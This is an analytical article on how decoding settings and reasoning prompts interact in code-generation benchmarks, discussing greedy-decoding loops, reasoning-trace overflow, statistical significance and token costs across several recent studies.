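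The first two rows come from the same paper. Li and colleagues sampled plans and code together for ordinary chain of thought, but for their own method they sampled 20 plans and wrote one program for each at temperature 0. ChatGPT's HumanEval score rose from 53.3% with ordinary chain of thought to 60.6% with their method, a gain that combines the effects of a better plan format and a safer way of writing code. Both methods average over many texts C in the sum, but temperature 0 can raise P(pass | C) by removing slips from the code, regardless of the plan's format.

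One of their tests suggests that the format matters more than the decoder. When they replaced the branches and loops in the plans with ordinary chain-of-thought steps, but kept the lines that name the program's input and output, the score was 55.7%. If they also generated this version's code at temperature 0, the change of decoder and the input-output lines together account for about 2.4 of the 7.35 points.

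Some systems use different decoding settings for reasoning and code. *Thyme* (2025), which answers questions about images partly by writing code, samples its reasoning during training but switches to temperature 0 whenever it starts writing code, because high temperatures made the code unreliable.

Yeo and colleagues used greedy decoding for all their prompts, so a change of decoder can't explain the differences in their scores. With Llama-3-8B on HumanEval, the direct prompt scored 54.4%, a step-by-step prompt 59.8%, and grounded objectives 62.4%. With the 70-billion-parameter version, the scores were 76.9%, 79.3% and 80.3%. They ran each prompt ten times, but repeated greedy runs have only small numerical differences. The average therefore covers far fewer lines of reasoning than ten samples would, and it doesn't show how the prompts would perform under sampling.

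In *StoryCoder*, the decoding setup may give the new method an advantage. The ten programs for each task come from five stories, each used with and without the original description, while the plain baseline draws ten programs from one prompt. If the baseline also used temperature 0.2, its programs were probably much alike, and pass@10 tends to be higher when programs vary. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) varied the temperature from 0 to 1.2 and found that pass@k rose with it, both for plain sampling and for a method that writes down ideas first. On Codeforces contest problems, the stories raised the average for eight open models from 19.0% to 28.6%, but part of this gain may therefore come from too little variety in the baseline.

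If one of these papers reported a gain of 7 points and another reported 8, that would not show that the second paper's prompt is better, because the gains also depend on the decoding method, the number of attempts, and the baseline prompt.

### The four-cell experiment

To separate the effects, an evaluator can run both prompts under both decoders on the same tasks, keeping the output budget, the examples and the extraction script fixed. Here are some invented scores:

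| | Direct prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt | Effect of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 60 | 61 | +1 |
| Sampling | 54 | 62 | +8 |
| Effect of sampling | −6 | +1 | |

The interaction is the prompt's effect under sampling minus its effect under greedy decoding, or 8 − 1 = 7 points. Subtracting the effect of switching from greedy decoding to sampling without the prompt from the same effect with it also gives 1 − (−6) = 7. If the interaction were zero, the prompt would add the same amount under either decoder, and testing it under one would be enough to measure its effect.

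Comparing only "greedy, direct" (60) with "sampled, chain of thought" (62) mixes three effects:

2 = 1 (prompt, under greedy decoding) − 6 (sampling, with the direct prompt) + 7 (interaction)

Nobody who changed only the prompt would see a gain of 2 points.

Two-stage methods, which generate reasoning and then code, need more test conditions. If each stage can be greedy or sampled, a chain-of-thought prompt has four conditions and a direct prompt has two. Li and colleagues' main comparison leaves out ordinary chain of thought with sampled reasoning and code generated at temperature 0.

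An interaction is hard to measure precisely because it combines the noise of four scores. The best estimate works task by task. For each task, take the pass rates in the four cells and calculate

d = (sampled, chain of thought − sampled, direct) − (greedy, chain of thought − greedy, direct)

The average of d is the interaction, and its standard error is the standard deviation of d divided by √N, where N is the number of tasks. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the standard error is 3.9 points on HumanEval and 1.5 on BigCodeBench. Even the 7-point interaction in the example would be less than two standard errors on HumanEval.

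*What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), an account of training models with reinforcement learning, describes a case in which the apparent effect of training reversed when the model's thinking mode was switched on. The model was a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, tested on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Under plain greedy decoding, training seemed to raise the score from 10.0% to 26.7%. With thinking mode on, the trained version scored 22.2% and the original 45.8%. The account calls this an effect of the "decoding mode", but thinking mode also adds a reasoning trace. The scores don't separate the effect of the trace from the effect of any change in how the model picked its tokens.

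### Temperature and prompts on olympiad mathematics

Salah and Muneer (2026), in *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models*, crossed the two settings on mathematics. They gave 39 olympiad-level problems to xAI's Grok-4.1, whose interface lets the user turn built-in reasoning on or off. They combined two prompts, with and without "Solve this step by step", with both reasoning modes and four temperatures, and generated one answer per problem in each of the 16 conditions. With built-in reasoning on, the model solved this many problems:

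| Temperature | Direct prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 23 | 21 | −2 |
| 0.7 | 23 | 20 | −3 |
| 1.0 | 20 | 23 | +3 |

Salah and Muneer conclude that the direct prompt works best at moderate temperatures and the step-by-step prompt at the extremes, so users should choose temperature and prompt together. The advice is reasonable, but these results provide little support for it. Even if the prompt changed only three answers at temperature 1.0, all for the better, the exact McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.25. A single score on 39 problems has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, or three problems.

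Their most striking result has the same weakness. They report that built-in reasoning multiplied accuracy by 6 at temperature 0 and by 14.3 at temperature 1.0. Across both prompts, the model with reasoning gave 42 correct answers out of 78 at temperature 0 and 43 at 1.0. The multiplier grew because the model without reasoning went from seven correct answers to three.

### Experiments on code

The study of ChatGPT's non-determinism mainly examined variation between answers, but it also compared coding prompts with and without a request for reasoning at temperatures 0 and 1. The score is the average share of tests that a program passes, so a partly correct program earns partial credit. On CodeContests, asking for reasoning raised GPT-3.5's score from 0.15 to 0.19 at temperature 0 but lowered it from 0.16 to 0.15 at temperature 1. The effect of asking for reasoning was therefore 5 percentage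 points lower at temperature 1, give or take 2 for rounding. The variation between the five answers to each problem suggests that rerunning the experiment would typically change this difference by about one point. The difference is therefore probably real for this model and these problems, though it might not be the same on another set of problems.

Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility*, compared prompts at temperatures 0.5 and 1.0, without a greedy condition. Their chain-of-thought prompt requires a section of pseudocode before the program. The tasks were the 210 problems of MHPP and 298 from BigCodeBench. All the percentages below correspond to whole numbers of tasks, which suggests that each score comes from one program per task, so the table gives the tasks solved with the direct prompt and then with the chain-of-thought prompt:

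| Model and benchmark | T = 0.5 | T = 1.0 | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B, MHPP | 36 → 17 | 22 → 21 | +18 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, MHPP | 53 → 45 | 45 → 43 | +6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, MHPP | 55 → 58 | 44 → 53 | +6 |
| The same, with a warning about typos | 68 → 65 | 57 → 61 | +7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, BigCodeBench | 22 → 31 | 22 → 30 | −1 |

In four of the five rows, the chain-of-thought prompt does better relative to the direct prompt at the higher temperature, mostly because results with the direct prompt get worse. On MHPP, models given the direct prompt solved 8 to 14 fewer tasks when the temperature rose. With the chain-of-thought prompt, they solved at most five fewer, and CodeLlama solved four more. This is the opposite of what the argument from length predicts, and it suggests that a written plan can prevent some of the errors that sampling introduces into the code.

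CodeLlama's loss of 19 tasks at temperature 0.5 is too large to attribute to chance, since even the least favourable split of gains and losses gives a p-value of about 0.01. The interactions of six or seven tasks could easily be noise. Across all their comparisons, Liu and colleagues found no significant difference between the two prompts (p = 0.705). They still reject the hypothesis that the prompts are equivalent, arguing that the effects differ between models, but that test doesn't establish such a difference.

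The chain-of-thought prompt helped more when Qwen had several attempts. At temperature 0.5, it added 1.4 points to pass@1 on MHPP but 7.6 points to pass@10. The sum over reasoning texts may explain this, since ten samples can contain ten different plans and only one has to be good.

Liu and colleagues mainly asked whether reasoning makes models more fragile when the task description contains typos, synonyms or other small changes. When they flipped the case of some letters in a scheduling task, Qwen planned a simulation that tracks the current time instead of a priority queue. On average, though, the seven kinds of change shifted scores by about 13% of the original score with both the chain-of-thought prompt and the direct prompt. Changes to word endings affected the chain-of-thought prompt more, while synonyms affected the direct prompt more.

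The sign of the interaction can also change within a single model. Cheng and Mastropaolo (2026), in *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models*, tested OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on 230 Python and 230 Java tasks from the CoderEval benchmark, at temperatures 0 and 1. Two of their prompts differ only in a rule that asks the model to think step by step and keep the reasoning private. Adding this rule changed the number of solved tasks as follows:

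| Language and examples in the prompt | T = 0 | T = 1 | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, none | +5 | −3 | −8 |
| Python, three fixed | +3 | −2 | −5 |
| Python, three similar to the task | +4 | −2 | −6 |
| Java, none | +6 | −1 | −7 |
| Java, three fixed | +2 | +8 | +6 |
| Java, three similar to the task | +4 | +11 | +7 |

In the first four rows, the rule helps under greedy decoding and slightly hurts under sampling, as in the GPT-3.5 experiment. For Java with examples, it helps more under sampling. Most of these changes are small enough to be due to chance, and Cheng and Mastropaolo's significance tests don't isolate the rule's effect because they compare each prompt with a much shorter one. The rule may also have prompted little extra reasoning. Liu and colleagues left the same model out of their comparison of prompts because it reasons before answering whatever the prompt says.

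## Why greedy decoding fails for models trained to reason at length

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it starts on the program, and greedy decoding can trap it in a loop, repeating the same text without progress. A looping model usually reaches its output limit before it writes any code, so the task counts as failed. In 2025 the companies that make reasoning models began to advise against greedy decoding, though some researchers still use it to evaluate these models.

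### What the makers advise

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the open reasoning model R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, reported that greedy decoding made long outputs repeat themselves more often and made scores vary widely between checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. The Huawei team behind PanGu-Coder had used greedy decoding to track training progress, but this no longer works if the score varies between checkpoints for reasons unrelated to progress.

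DeepSeek therefore reported sampled pass@1, drawing responses at temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.95 and allowing up to 32,768 tokens for each. It drew more samples per problem on small benchmarks, with 64 for each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 compared with eight for each problem in LiveCodeBench. R1's published LiveCodeBench score of 65.9% is an average over those eight samples per problem.

Smaller models trained on R1's output come with the same advice. NVIDIA's page for the 8-billion-parameter Llama version includes DeepSeek's recommendation to use a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 to prevent endless repetition. The recommendation explicitly covers benchmarking.

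Qwen3's *Quickstart* tells users "DO NOT use greedy decoding" in thinking mode, because it can lead to worse performance and endless repetition. It recommends a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 20, which restricts sampling to the 20 most likely tokens. With thinking switched off, it suggests a temperature of 0.7 but doesn't warn against greedy decoding. This is consistent with the results for models not trained to reason at length that are about as strong as GPT-4o, which score almost the same with greedy decoding as with sampling.

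For some later versions, Qwen also suggests a presence penalty, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared in the output. The penalty can reduce repetition, but a high value sometimes makes the model mix languages. It also seems poorly suited to code, since programs have to reuse variable names.

Some researchers still use greedy decoding. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used it in *A State-Transition Framework for Efficient LLM Reasoning* on models built from R1's smaller versions, with HumanEval among the benchmarks. Several of them work at Alibaba, the company behind Qwen.

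### Which models loop

Language models repeated themselves under greedy decoding before reasoning models existed. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, note that the problem became less severe as models grew and their training data improved, then returned with reasoning models. They suggest that the training text is partly responsible, because it contains many steps that go back to an earlier point, such as restating a fact or starting again.

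They tested nine open reasoning models on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025, with 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. A response counted as looping if some sequence of 30 words or tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. All nine models looped at low temperature, at very different rates:

| Model | Looping responses at low temperature |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
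| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

Twenty greedy responses to the same problem are nearly identical, so each rate is effectively based on only 60 samples, one per problem, and has a standard error of up to about 6 percentage points. The differences between large and small models are much bigger than that.

Three of these models were distilled, meaning that a smaller "student" model learned from text written by a larger "teacher". OpenThinker3-1.5B, for example, learned from QwQ-32B. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop as rarely as the teacher does, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the extra loops to errors in what the student learned. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B also looped more often on harder problems, in 51% of responses to the hardest and 13% of responses to the easiest.

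### A hard step next to an easy one

Pipis and colleagues propose two ways that errors in learning turn into loops. In one, the next useful step is hard to learn and a repeating step is easy. On a contest problem, the useful step might be choosing the right algorithm, which depends on the problem's details, while the easy step might be restating the problem, which works the same way for every problem.

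Suppose the training text contains n kinds of situation, all equally common, and each calls for a different useful step. In every situation the text takes the useful step with probability 1 − p and the easy step with probability p. The student can't tell the situations apart, so it has to use the same probabilities in all of them: q₀ for the easy step and q₁ to qₙ for the useful ones. Training pushes it towards the values that maximise the average log-probability of the training text,

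p log q₀ + ((1 − p)/n) · (log q₁ + log q₂ + … + log qₙ)

with all the q's adding up to 1. The maximum is where each q equals the overall frequency of its step. The easy step therefore keeps its probability p, while each useful step gets only (1 − p)/n.

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the useful step appears 70% of the time in the training text, so greedy decoding with the teacher's probabilities would always choose it. The student assigns a probability of 0.30 to the easy step and 0.7/5 = 0.14 to each of the five look-alikes. Greedy decoding therefore picks the easy step, returns to the same choice with the same probabilities, and picks it again. This happens whenever n is greater than (1 − p)/p, which is 2.33 here, so three look-alikes would be enough.

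Applying the temperature formula to the student's probabilities shows how much sampling helps:

| Temperature | Chance of the easy step | Chance of the right useful step | Chance of ten repeats in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% | 35% |
| 0.6 | 42% | 12% | 0.02% |
| 1 | 30% | 14% | less than 0.001% |

Sampling at the recommended temperature of 0.6 almost always prevents long loops, but it doesn't teach the student which step to take. The student still takes the right step only 12% of the time, and nearly half the time it takes a wrong one that looks similar.

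To test the idea, Pipis and colleagues trained a small model to navigate artificial graphs. A start node leads to a junction with five branches, one of which leads to the goal. The hard step is choosing the right branch. The training routes move towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jump back to the start with probability 0.3. Under greedy decoding, the model mostly bounced between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.5% of tests, while choosing a branch at random would have reached it in 20%.

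In a version where the training routes sometimes included wrong branches, accuracy was near zero under greedy decoding and 72% at temperature 1. Even at temperature 1, the model's routes averaged 67 steps, compared with 25 for a model that had learned the task perfectly. Shortening the branches, which made the right one easier to learn, almost eliminated the loops even under greedy decoding.

A similar loop appeared in a real trace. OpenThinker3-1.5B had to group twelve letters into six two-letter words, and it kept restating that each word was a sorted pair. The researchers gave the text before the loop to the model's teacher, QwQ-32B, which continued it with greedy decoding. QwQ-32B made substantial progress and did not loop.

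### The same small error at every restart

Loops can also form even when no step is hard to learn. Suppose five approaches are equally promising and the teacher picks each with probability 0.2. The student's estimates will be slightly off, say 0.22 for one approach and 0.19 for another. Greedy decoding picks the one at 0.22. If that approach fails and the student starts again, the choice is almost the same, and if its estimates are off in the same way, it picks the failed approach again.

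The errors tend to recur. In a graph task where all five branches were equally good guesses, the model's most probable branch was the same on 80% of consecutive visits to the junction. Its second most probable branch was the same on 60%. Greedy decoding never took that second branch, so the model was not merely copying its earlier moves. Greedy decoding reached the goal in 44% of tests and sampling in about 99%.

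Raising the temperature almost completely fixes the problem in this case, because the underlying errors are small. At temperature 1, the student's routes were as short as the teacher's. Training on routes that slightly favoured untried branches also worked. Greedy decoding then never revisited a branch and always reached the goal.

On a problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, OpenThinker3-1.5B made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again, and made the same mistake several more times.

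Whatever starts a loop, repetition makes it harder to leave, because the model assigns a higher probability to repeating again. In the graph task, making one training example in a thousand a pure loop was enough to push the probability of another repeat towards 1 as a loop went on. The temperature table above assumes fixed probabilities, so it underestimates how hard it is to escape a loop that has been running for a while.

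After Taehyun Kim pointed out a technical fault in the graph experiments, Pipis and colleagues retrained the affected models and revised the results, but their main conclusions stayed the same. The fault did not affect the tests of real models, though the evidence for the two mechanisms there is thinner and consists mainly of individual traces. Those tests also used math problems. Similar loops are likely in reasoning about code, which also involves restating, checking and restarting, but the 76% rate is weak evidence of how often they occur on programming tasks.

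### What greedy decoding costs in points

A paper from October 2026 shows how much looping can lower a score, again on mathematics. Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts*, trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters on small sets of problems and scored each resulting version in two ways. One score averaged four samples per problem at temperature 0.6, and the other came from a single greedy response. These are some of the averages over six mathematics benchmarks:

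| Model | Sampled | Greedy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, before further training | 53.6 | 38.7 |
| The same, trained on all 1,389 problems | 56.6 | 46.1 |
| The same, trained on 56 problems chosen by the SHIFT-ES method | 57.0 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, before further training | 19.9 | 22.8 |
| The same, trained on all 1,389 problems | 40.1 | 41.8 |

Jiang and colleagues report a gap of 12 to 18 points for the distilled reasoning model, although the gap is 10.5 points for the version trained on all the problems. The two scores differ by at most 1.7 points for every trained version of Qwen2.5-Math, which is not a reasoning model.

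Greedy scores for the reasoning model were also much less stable. Across four repetitions of the same training, the standard deviation of the average score was between 0.4 and 1.7 points with sampling and between 2.0 and 9.6 with greedy decoding. Some of this difference arises because the sampled scores average four samples, but that can at most halve the noise. DeepSeek had reported similar instability between checkpoints. This instability can mislead a developer comparing training methods. Four ways of choosing 56 training problems had almost the same scores with sampling, but with greedy decoding one of them, SHIFT-ES, scored almost 6 points below the best.

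Part of the gap may come from different token limits, and there isn't enough data to correct for this. The greedy responses were limited to 12,288 tokens and the sampled ones to 32,768, so a greedy response that would have finished after 15,000 tokens counted as a failure. A longer limit wouldn't help a response stuck in a loop, but it might let others finish.

Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, found a similar gap for the same distilled model on 300 mathematics problems. The model scored 61.7% with greedy decoding and 73.3% at temperature 0.6. Of the greedy failures, 92% had hit the length limit, and 54.8% of those became correct when the model had to answer at some earlier point in its reasoning. Counting them as solved would raise the greedy score to about 81%. That figure is optimistic because it assumes someone knows where to stop each response, but it suggests that the model often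 had what it needed to answer before it ran out of tokens.

Models that haven't been trained to reason at length can also loop. Fan also tested Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B before further training, and 63% of its greedy responses looped. It scored 12.7% with greedy decoding and 31.5% at temperature 0.6, whereas Jiang and colleagues found greedy decoding slightly better for the same model. Something other than the decoding rule, perhaps the prompt, must explain the disagreement.

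### Overflow on programming tasks

The most direct evidence for code comes from *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, November 2026), which ran seven open reasoning models with greedy decoding and an output budget of about 32,000 tokens. In the paper, overflow means that a model uses the whole budget without finishing its reasoning trace, which leaves no room for an answer.

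The models were three sizes of Qwen3 (8, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and four others with 7 or 8 billion: DeepSeek's distilled Llama, OLMo 3 from the research institute Ai2, and two from NVIDIA, OpenReasoning and OpenCodeReasoning. Each wrote one response per task in six benchmark settings:

| Setting | Tasks | Overflow |
|---|---|---|
| EvalPlus (HumanEval and MBPP with more tests) | 542 | Rare for most models, but 27.7% for OpenReasoning |
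| BigCodeBench | 1,140 | Generally lower than on contest problems |
| LiveCodeBench | 342 | High for several models |
| CodeContests | 165 | High for several models |
| CRUXEval, predicting a function's output | 800 | Low for most models |
| CRUXEval, finding an input that gives a certain output | 800 | High for the distilled Llama and both NVIDIA models |

For several combinations of model and benchmark, more than half of all responses overflowed. Finding an input in CRUXEval and solving a contest problem both require search, so a model has many chances to try something, fail and start again. Long programs don't explain the overflow, since a CRUXEval answer is very short. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models overflowed much less often. The 8-billion-parameter model overflowed on 21.4% of tasks, averaged over the six settings, while the 32-billion-parameter model almost never overflowed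 on EvalPlus, BigCodeBench or CRUXEval.

Twist and colleagues then looked for loops. Their script took the last 64 characters of a trace, found the nearest earlier copy, and followed the repeating pattern backwards. It counted a loop only if the pattern covered at least 2,000 characters and three full cycles, and it would miss ideas repeated in new words. Even by this strict test, 94% of the overflowed responses contained a loop. The share was 85% to 100% for six of the models and 62% for OLMo 3.

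Long reasoning without a loop usually ended in an answer. Among responses that reasoned for more than 16,000 tokens and still answered, 99% had no loop, compared with only 22% of all responses that used more than half the budget. Together with the 94%, these figures imply that about five in six responses that used more than half the budget never reached an answer.

### Reasoning on, off and cut short

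Twist and colleagues also ran the models with reasoning switched off, inserting an empty reasoning trace so that they had to answer at once. On EvalPlus and BigCodeBench, neither mode was consistently better. On contest problems, reasoning helped the Qwen3 models considerably. It raised the largest model's score by 25 percentage points on LiveCodeBench and 30 on CodeContests, or roughly 85 and 50 more tasks solved, respectively. On the two CRUXEval settings, reasoning raised the Qwen3 models' scores by 34 points on average.

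The models that overflowed most gained much less from reasoning. OLMo 3 did as well or better without it on several benchmarks, the distilled Llama was weak on contest problems in both modes, and the two NVIDIA models often did better on CRUXEval with reasoning off. A response that overflows scores zero however good its reasoning was, so turning reasoning off can raise a score simply because the model then produces an answer.

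A compromise is to let the model reason up to a limit and then make it answer. The researchers set limits from 0 to 28,000 tokens in steps of 4,000. If the model was still reasoning at the limit, they inserted the marker that ends the trace, and the model wrote its answer with the rest of the token budget. Qwen's documentation describes a similar method that also inserts a sentence telling the model that time is short.

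For most models, accuracy rose steeply over the first few thousand tokens of reasoning and then levelled off. These are the results averaged over the six settings, compared with reasoning without a limit:

| Model | Result with the best limit |
|---|---|
| OpenCodeReasoning 7B | Almost 20 points higher |
| Qwen3-8B, OLMo 3 7B, distilled Llama 8B | Higher |
| Qwen3-14B and 32B | About the same or slightly higher |
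| OpenReasoning 7B | Best with no reasoning at all |

The researchers chose the best limit for each model after seeing the scores, which somewhat overstates the method's benefit, but a gain of 20 points is too large to come from that alone. No single limit suited every task. On contest problems, several models kept improving at higher limits, while on CRUXEval the Qwen3 models got most of the benefit within a few thousand tokens.

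The limits also saved tokens. The distilled Llama's average response fell from about 15,000 tokens to 7,900, and the number of tokens it used per correct answer fell from about 300,000 to 61,000. The second drop overstates the saving. At an accuracy of about 29%, responses of 15,000 tokens should work out to roughly 52,000 tokens per correct answer. The 300,000 figure is an average of separate figures for each benchmark, so benchmarks on which the model solved almost nothing probably dominate it.

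Prompting the models to reason more briefly was less reliable. Asking them to consider only a few key aspects, such as inputs and edge cases, cut Qwen3-8B's overflow from 21.4% to 3.6% at similar accuracy. But that request and another for concise reasoning lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 17 to 19 points, even though it had little overflow without them. Telling the models to use at most 8,000 tokens had little effect on most of them. Every prompt increased OpenReasoning's overflow. Even with the prompt that worked best for each, the distilled Llama overflowed on more than 34% of tasks and OpenCodeReasoning on more than 45%.

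### How much of the overflow comes from greedy decoding?

At least four of the seven models, the three Qwen3 models and the distilled Llama, come with advice against greedy decoding, which this study used. Twist and colleagues chose it as a controlled setting with little variation, and they acknowledge that another decoding rule might change reasoning length, looping and accuracy. Their overflow rates are a fair warning to anyone who runs these models at temperature 0, but don't show how often they would overflow at the recommended settings.

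The loops suggest that the difference could be large. Qwen3-8B overflowed on 21.4% of tasks, and at least 85% of its overflowed responses contained a loop. In the best case, where sampling broke every loop and the model then finished within the 32,000-token limit, its overflow rate would fall to about 3% or less. But in the graph experiments, sampling ended the loops and still left the model wandering when the right step was hard to learn. A model that wanders through a contest problem can also reach the token limit.

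Greedy decoding probably also distorts the comparison between reasoning on and off, since the makers' warnings concern long reasoning. It is likely to make reasoning look less useful than it is, especially for the models that overflow most. Some of the benefit of cutting reasoning short may also come from interrupting loops that sampling would have prevented.

A rerun could settle the matter by keeping the same models, tasks, prompts and output budget but sampling at each maker's recommended settings, with reasoning on and off. Eight samples per task, the number DeepSeek used for LiveCodeBench, would give a stable overflow rate. On LiveCodeBench and CodeContests alone, this would take about 28,000 responses with reasoning on, slightly more than the 26,500 the original study needed for all six settings.

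The rerun would have to include tasks on which the models finished under greedy decoding. Repeating only the overflowed tasks would exaggerate the benefit of sampling, because it could reveal the responses that sampling prevents from overflowing but not those that it causes to overflow. If the overflow rate across all the tasks fell close to zero, greedy decoding would have caused most of the overflow in the original study. If the rate stayed high, the cause would be the models and the difficulty of the problems.

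## What built-in reasoning adds to coding scores and what it costs

In a careful comparison of the same model with and without built-in reasoning, reasoning raised coding scores by 1.4 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. The result also depends on the output budget and on the effort level, which some companies now offer in place of a temperature setting. Both settings mattered much less for earlier models.

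### Why one model makes a better test than two

Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary ones in *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, asking ten models to predict what Python programs output. The newest reasoning models were close to perfect, while the earliest ordinary models did poorly on most of the programs. But the reasoning models were also newer and trained differently, so we can't tell from the gap how much the reasoning trace contributed.

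Switching reasoning on and off in one model avoids this problem because the weights stay the same. Huang and colleagues did this with Qwen3-32B in October 2026, and their results also show how a comparison between models can mislead. On MBPP Pro, Qwen3-32B scored 68.1% with reasoning off and slightly higher with it on. A 70-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 65.7%, so comparing it only with Qwen3-32B's reasoning-off score would make reasoning look harmful.

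A model with reasoning off may still do some reasoning without writing a trace, so this test measures only the effect of writing the trace out. Huang and colleagues also used a temperature of 0.6 in both modes, although Qwen suggests 0.7 when thinking is off.

### Results on 866 tasks

Huang and colleagues took tasks from three benchmarks. They used all 164 tasks in HumanEval Pro and 374 of the 378 in MBPP Pro, leaving out four whose reference solutions failed their own tests. The other 328 tasks came from BugsInPy, a collection of real bugs in open-source Python projects. For each bug, the prompt usually contained the faulty function, the command that runs the tests and, where available, the code of a failing test. The model had to return a corrected function.

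The researchers ran each mode five times on every task, with top-p 0.95 and a limit of 32,768 tokens. They stored the weights in 4 bits so that every model would fit on a single GPU.

| Benchmark | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Runs with a significant gain | Median reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval Pro | 71.1 | 76.5 | 2 of 5 | 3,318 |
| MBPP Pro | 68.1 | 69.5 | 0 of 5 | 2,221 |
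| BugsInPy | 3.5 | 7.9 | 4 of 5 | 3,469 |

On HumanEval Pro, scores were higher with reasoning in all five runs, by about nine tasks on average. Only two runs were significant by the exact McNemar test, but a net gain of nine tasks gives a p-value below 0.05 only if no more than 17 tasks changed outcome (13 gained and 4 lost). The average over the runs is stronger evidence, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 8.5 percentage points, though this interval accounts only for random variation from sampling on these 164 tasks.

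The MBPP Pro gain could easily be zero. Its interval runs from −0.8 to 3.6 points, and the score was lower with reasoning in one of the five runs.

On BugsInPy, reasoning raised the number of fixed bugs from about 12 to about 26. Because so few bugs were fixed in either mode, a difference this large is hard to attribute to chance. Even if none of the original 12 were among the 26 fixed with reasoning, the p-value would be about 0.03. More than 90% of the bugs still remained unfixed with reasoning. This may be partly because the model had only one attempt, got no feedback from the tests, and saw only part of the code when it was long.

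These gains are small compared with those on contest problems, where Twist and colleagues found that reasoning added 25 to 30 points for the same model. This may be because contest problems depend more on finding the right algorithm. The gains might also be different at full precision. Both modes used 4-bit weights, but small errors can build up more over a 3,000-token trace than over a short program.

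### Tokens per correct answer

On one HumanEval Pro task, which asks for the two closest numbers in a list, Qwen3-32B wrote 7,430 reasoning tokens and then a correct program of 103 tokens. A pass rate doesn't show this cost. Tokens per correct answer does, and the calculation is simple:

tokens per correct answer = total tokens generated on all tasks / number of tasks solved

The total includes the tokens spent on failures. Calculating it requires the mean length per task, but Huang and colleagues report medians, which are usually lower because a few very long traces pull the mean up. Their HumanEval Pro scores correspond to about 117 and 126 solved tasks. Suppose, for example, that the model writes an average of 300 tokens per task with reasoning off and 4,000 with it on.

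| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Total tokens for 164 tasks | 49,200 | 656,000 |
| Tasks solved | 117 | 126 |
| Tokens per correct answer | 421 | 5,206 |

Reasoning uses about 12 times as many tokens per correct answer. Each *additional* correct answer takes far more, about 67,000 tokens, because reasoning uses 606,800 extra tokens to solve nine more tasks. That may still be worthwhile for a programmer who would otherwise spend an hour on the problem. Someone with a good set of tests might do better to use the same number of tokens on 13 attempts per task without reasoning.

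When Huang and colleagues compared models, longer reasoning traces were not associated with higher scores. Qwen3-32B scored 76.5% on HumanEval Pro with a median trace of about 3,300 tokens, while three other reasoning models scored between 76.0% and 77.1% with medians of 2,400 to 2,500. Models split text into tokens differently, so small differences in these counts mean little.

The price per token can also be a poor measure of what a task costs. OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* gives GPT-6 Astra a lower estimated cost per task than earlier models, even though each token costs more. In several of the company's evaluations, Astra got better results with far fewer output tokens.

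### How much of the trace does the answer need?

Huang and colleagues also tested whether a model needs its whole trace. They collected 3,464 traces, one per task from each of four reasoning models, and cut each one after 25%, 50% or 75% of its tokens. They then gave Qwen3-32B, with reasoning off, the original task and the shortened trace, and had it write a new program. They did this three times for every trace.

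This procedure both removes part of the reasoning and has a fresh call to a model write the answer. If a program based on half of QwQ-32B's trace failed where QwQ-32B's own program had passed, either change could be responsible. To isolate the effect of the cut, the researchers compared results from the shortened traces with a regeneration baseline, in which Qwen3-32B wrote a program from the full trace. The rewriting itself had little effect on the two function-writing benchmarks, where programs written from full traces scored within 0.6 points of the original answers.

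The first row of the table below is the main experiment's score with reasoning off. The averages cover the traces of all four models.

| Share of the trace kept | HumanEval Pro, Qwen3-32B's traces | HumanEval Pro, average | MBPP Pro, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1 | 71.1 | 68.1 |
| 25% | 72.0 | 73.7 | 66.9 |
| 50% | 74.2 | 76.3 | 67.2 |
| 75% | 76.2 | 77.7 | 67.9 |
| All | 76.8 | 78.1 | 68.3 |

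Huang and colleagues found no significant loss from keeping only half the trace, and they conclude that reasoning models often write more than the solution needs. Their test was too strict to settle this, because they ran 180 comparisons and applied the Holm correction, which lowers the significance threshold to limit false positives across the whole set. For any result to count as significant, the smallest p-value had to be below 0.05/180, or about 0.0003. On HumanEval Pro, shortening the trace would have had to make the model fail at least 13 tasks it had solved and solve none it had failed, a drop of nearly 8 points. Reasoning had added only 5.4 points, so shortening the trace could have removed the whole benefit without the loss being significant.

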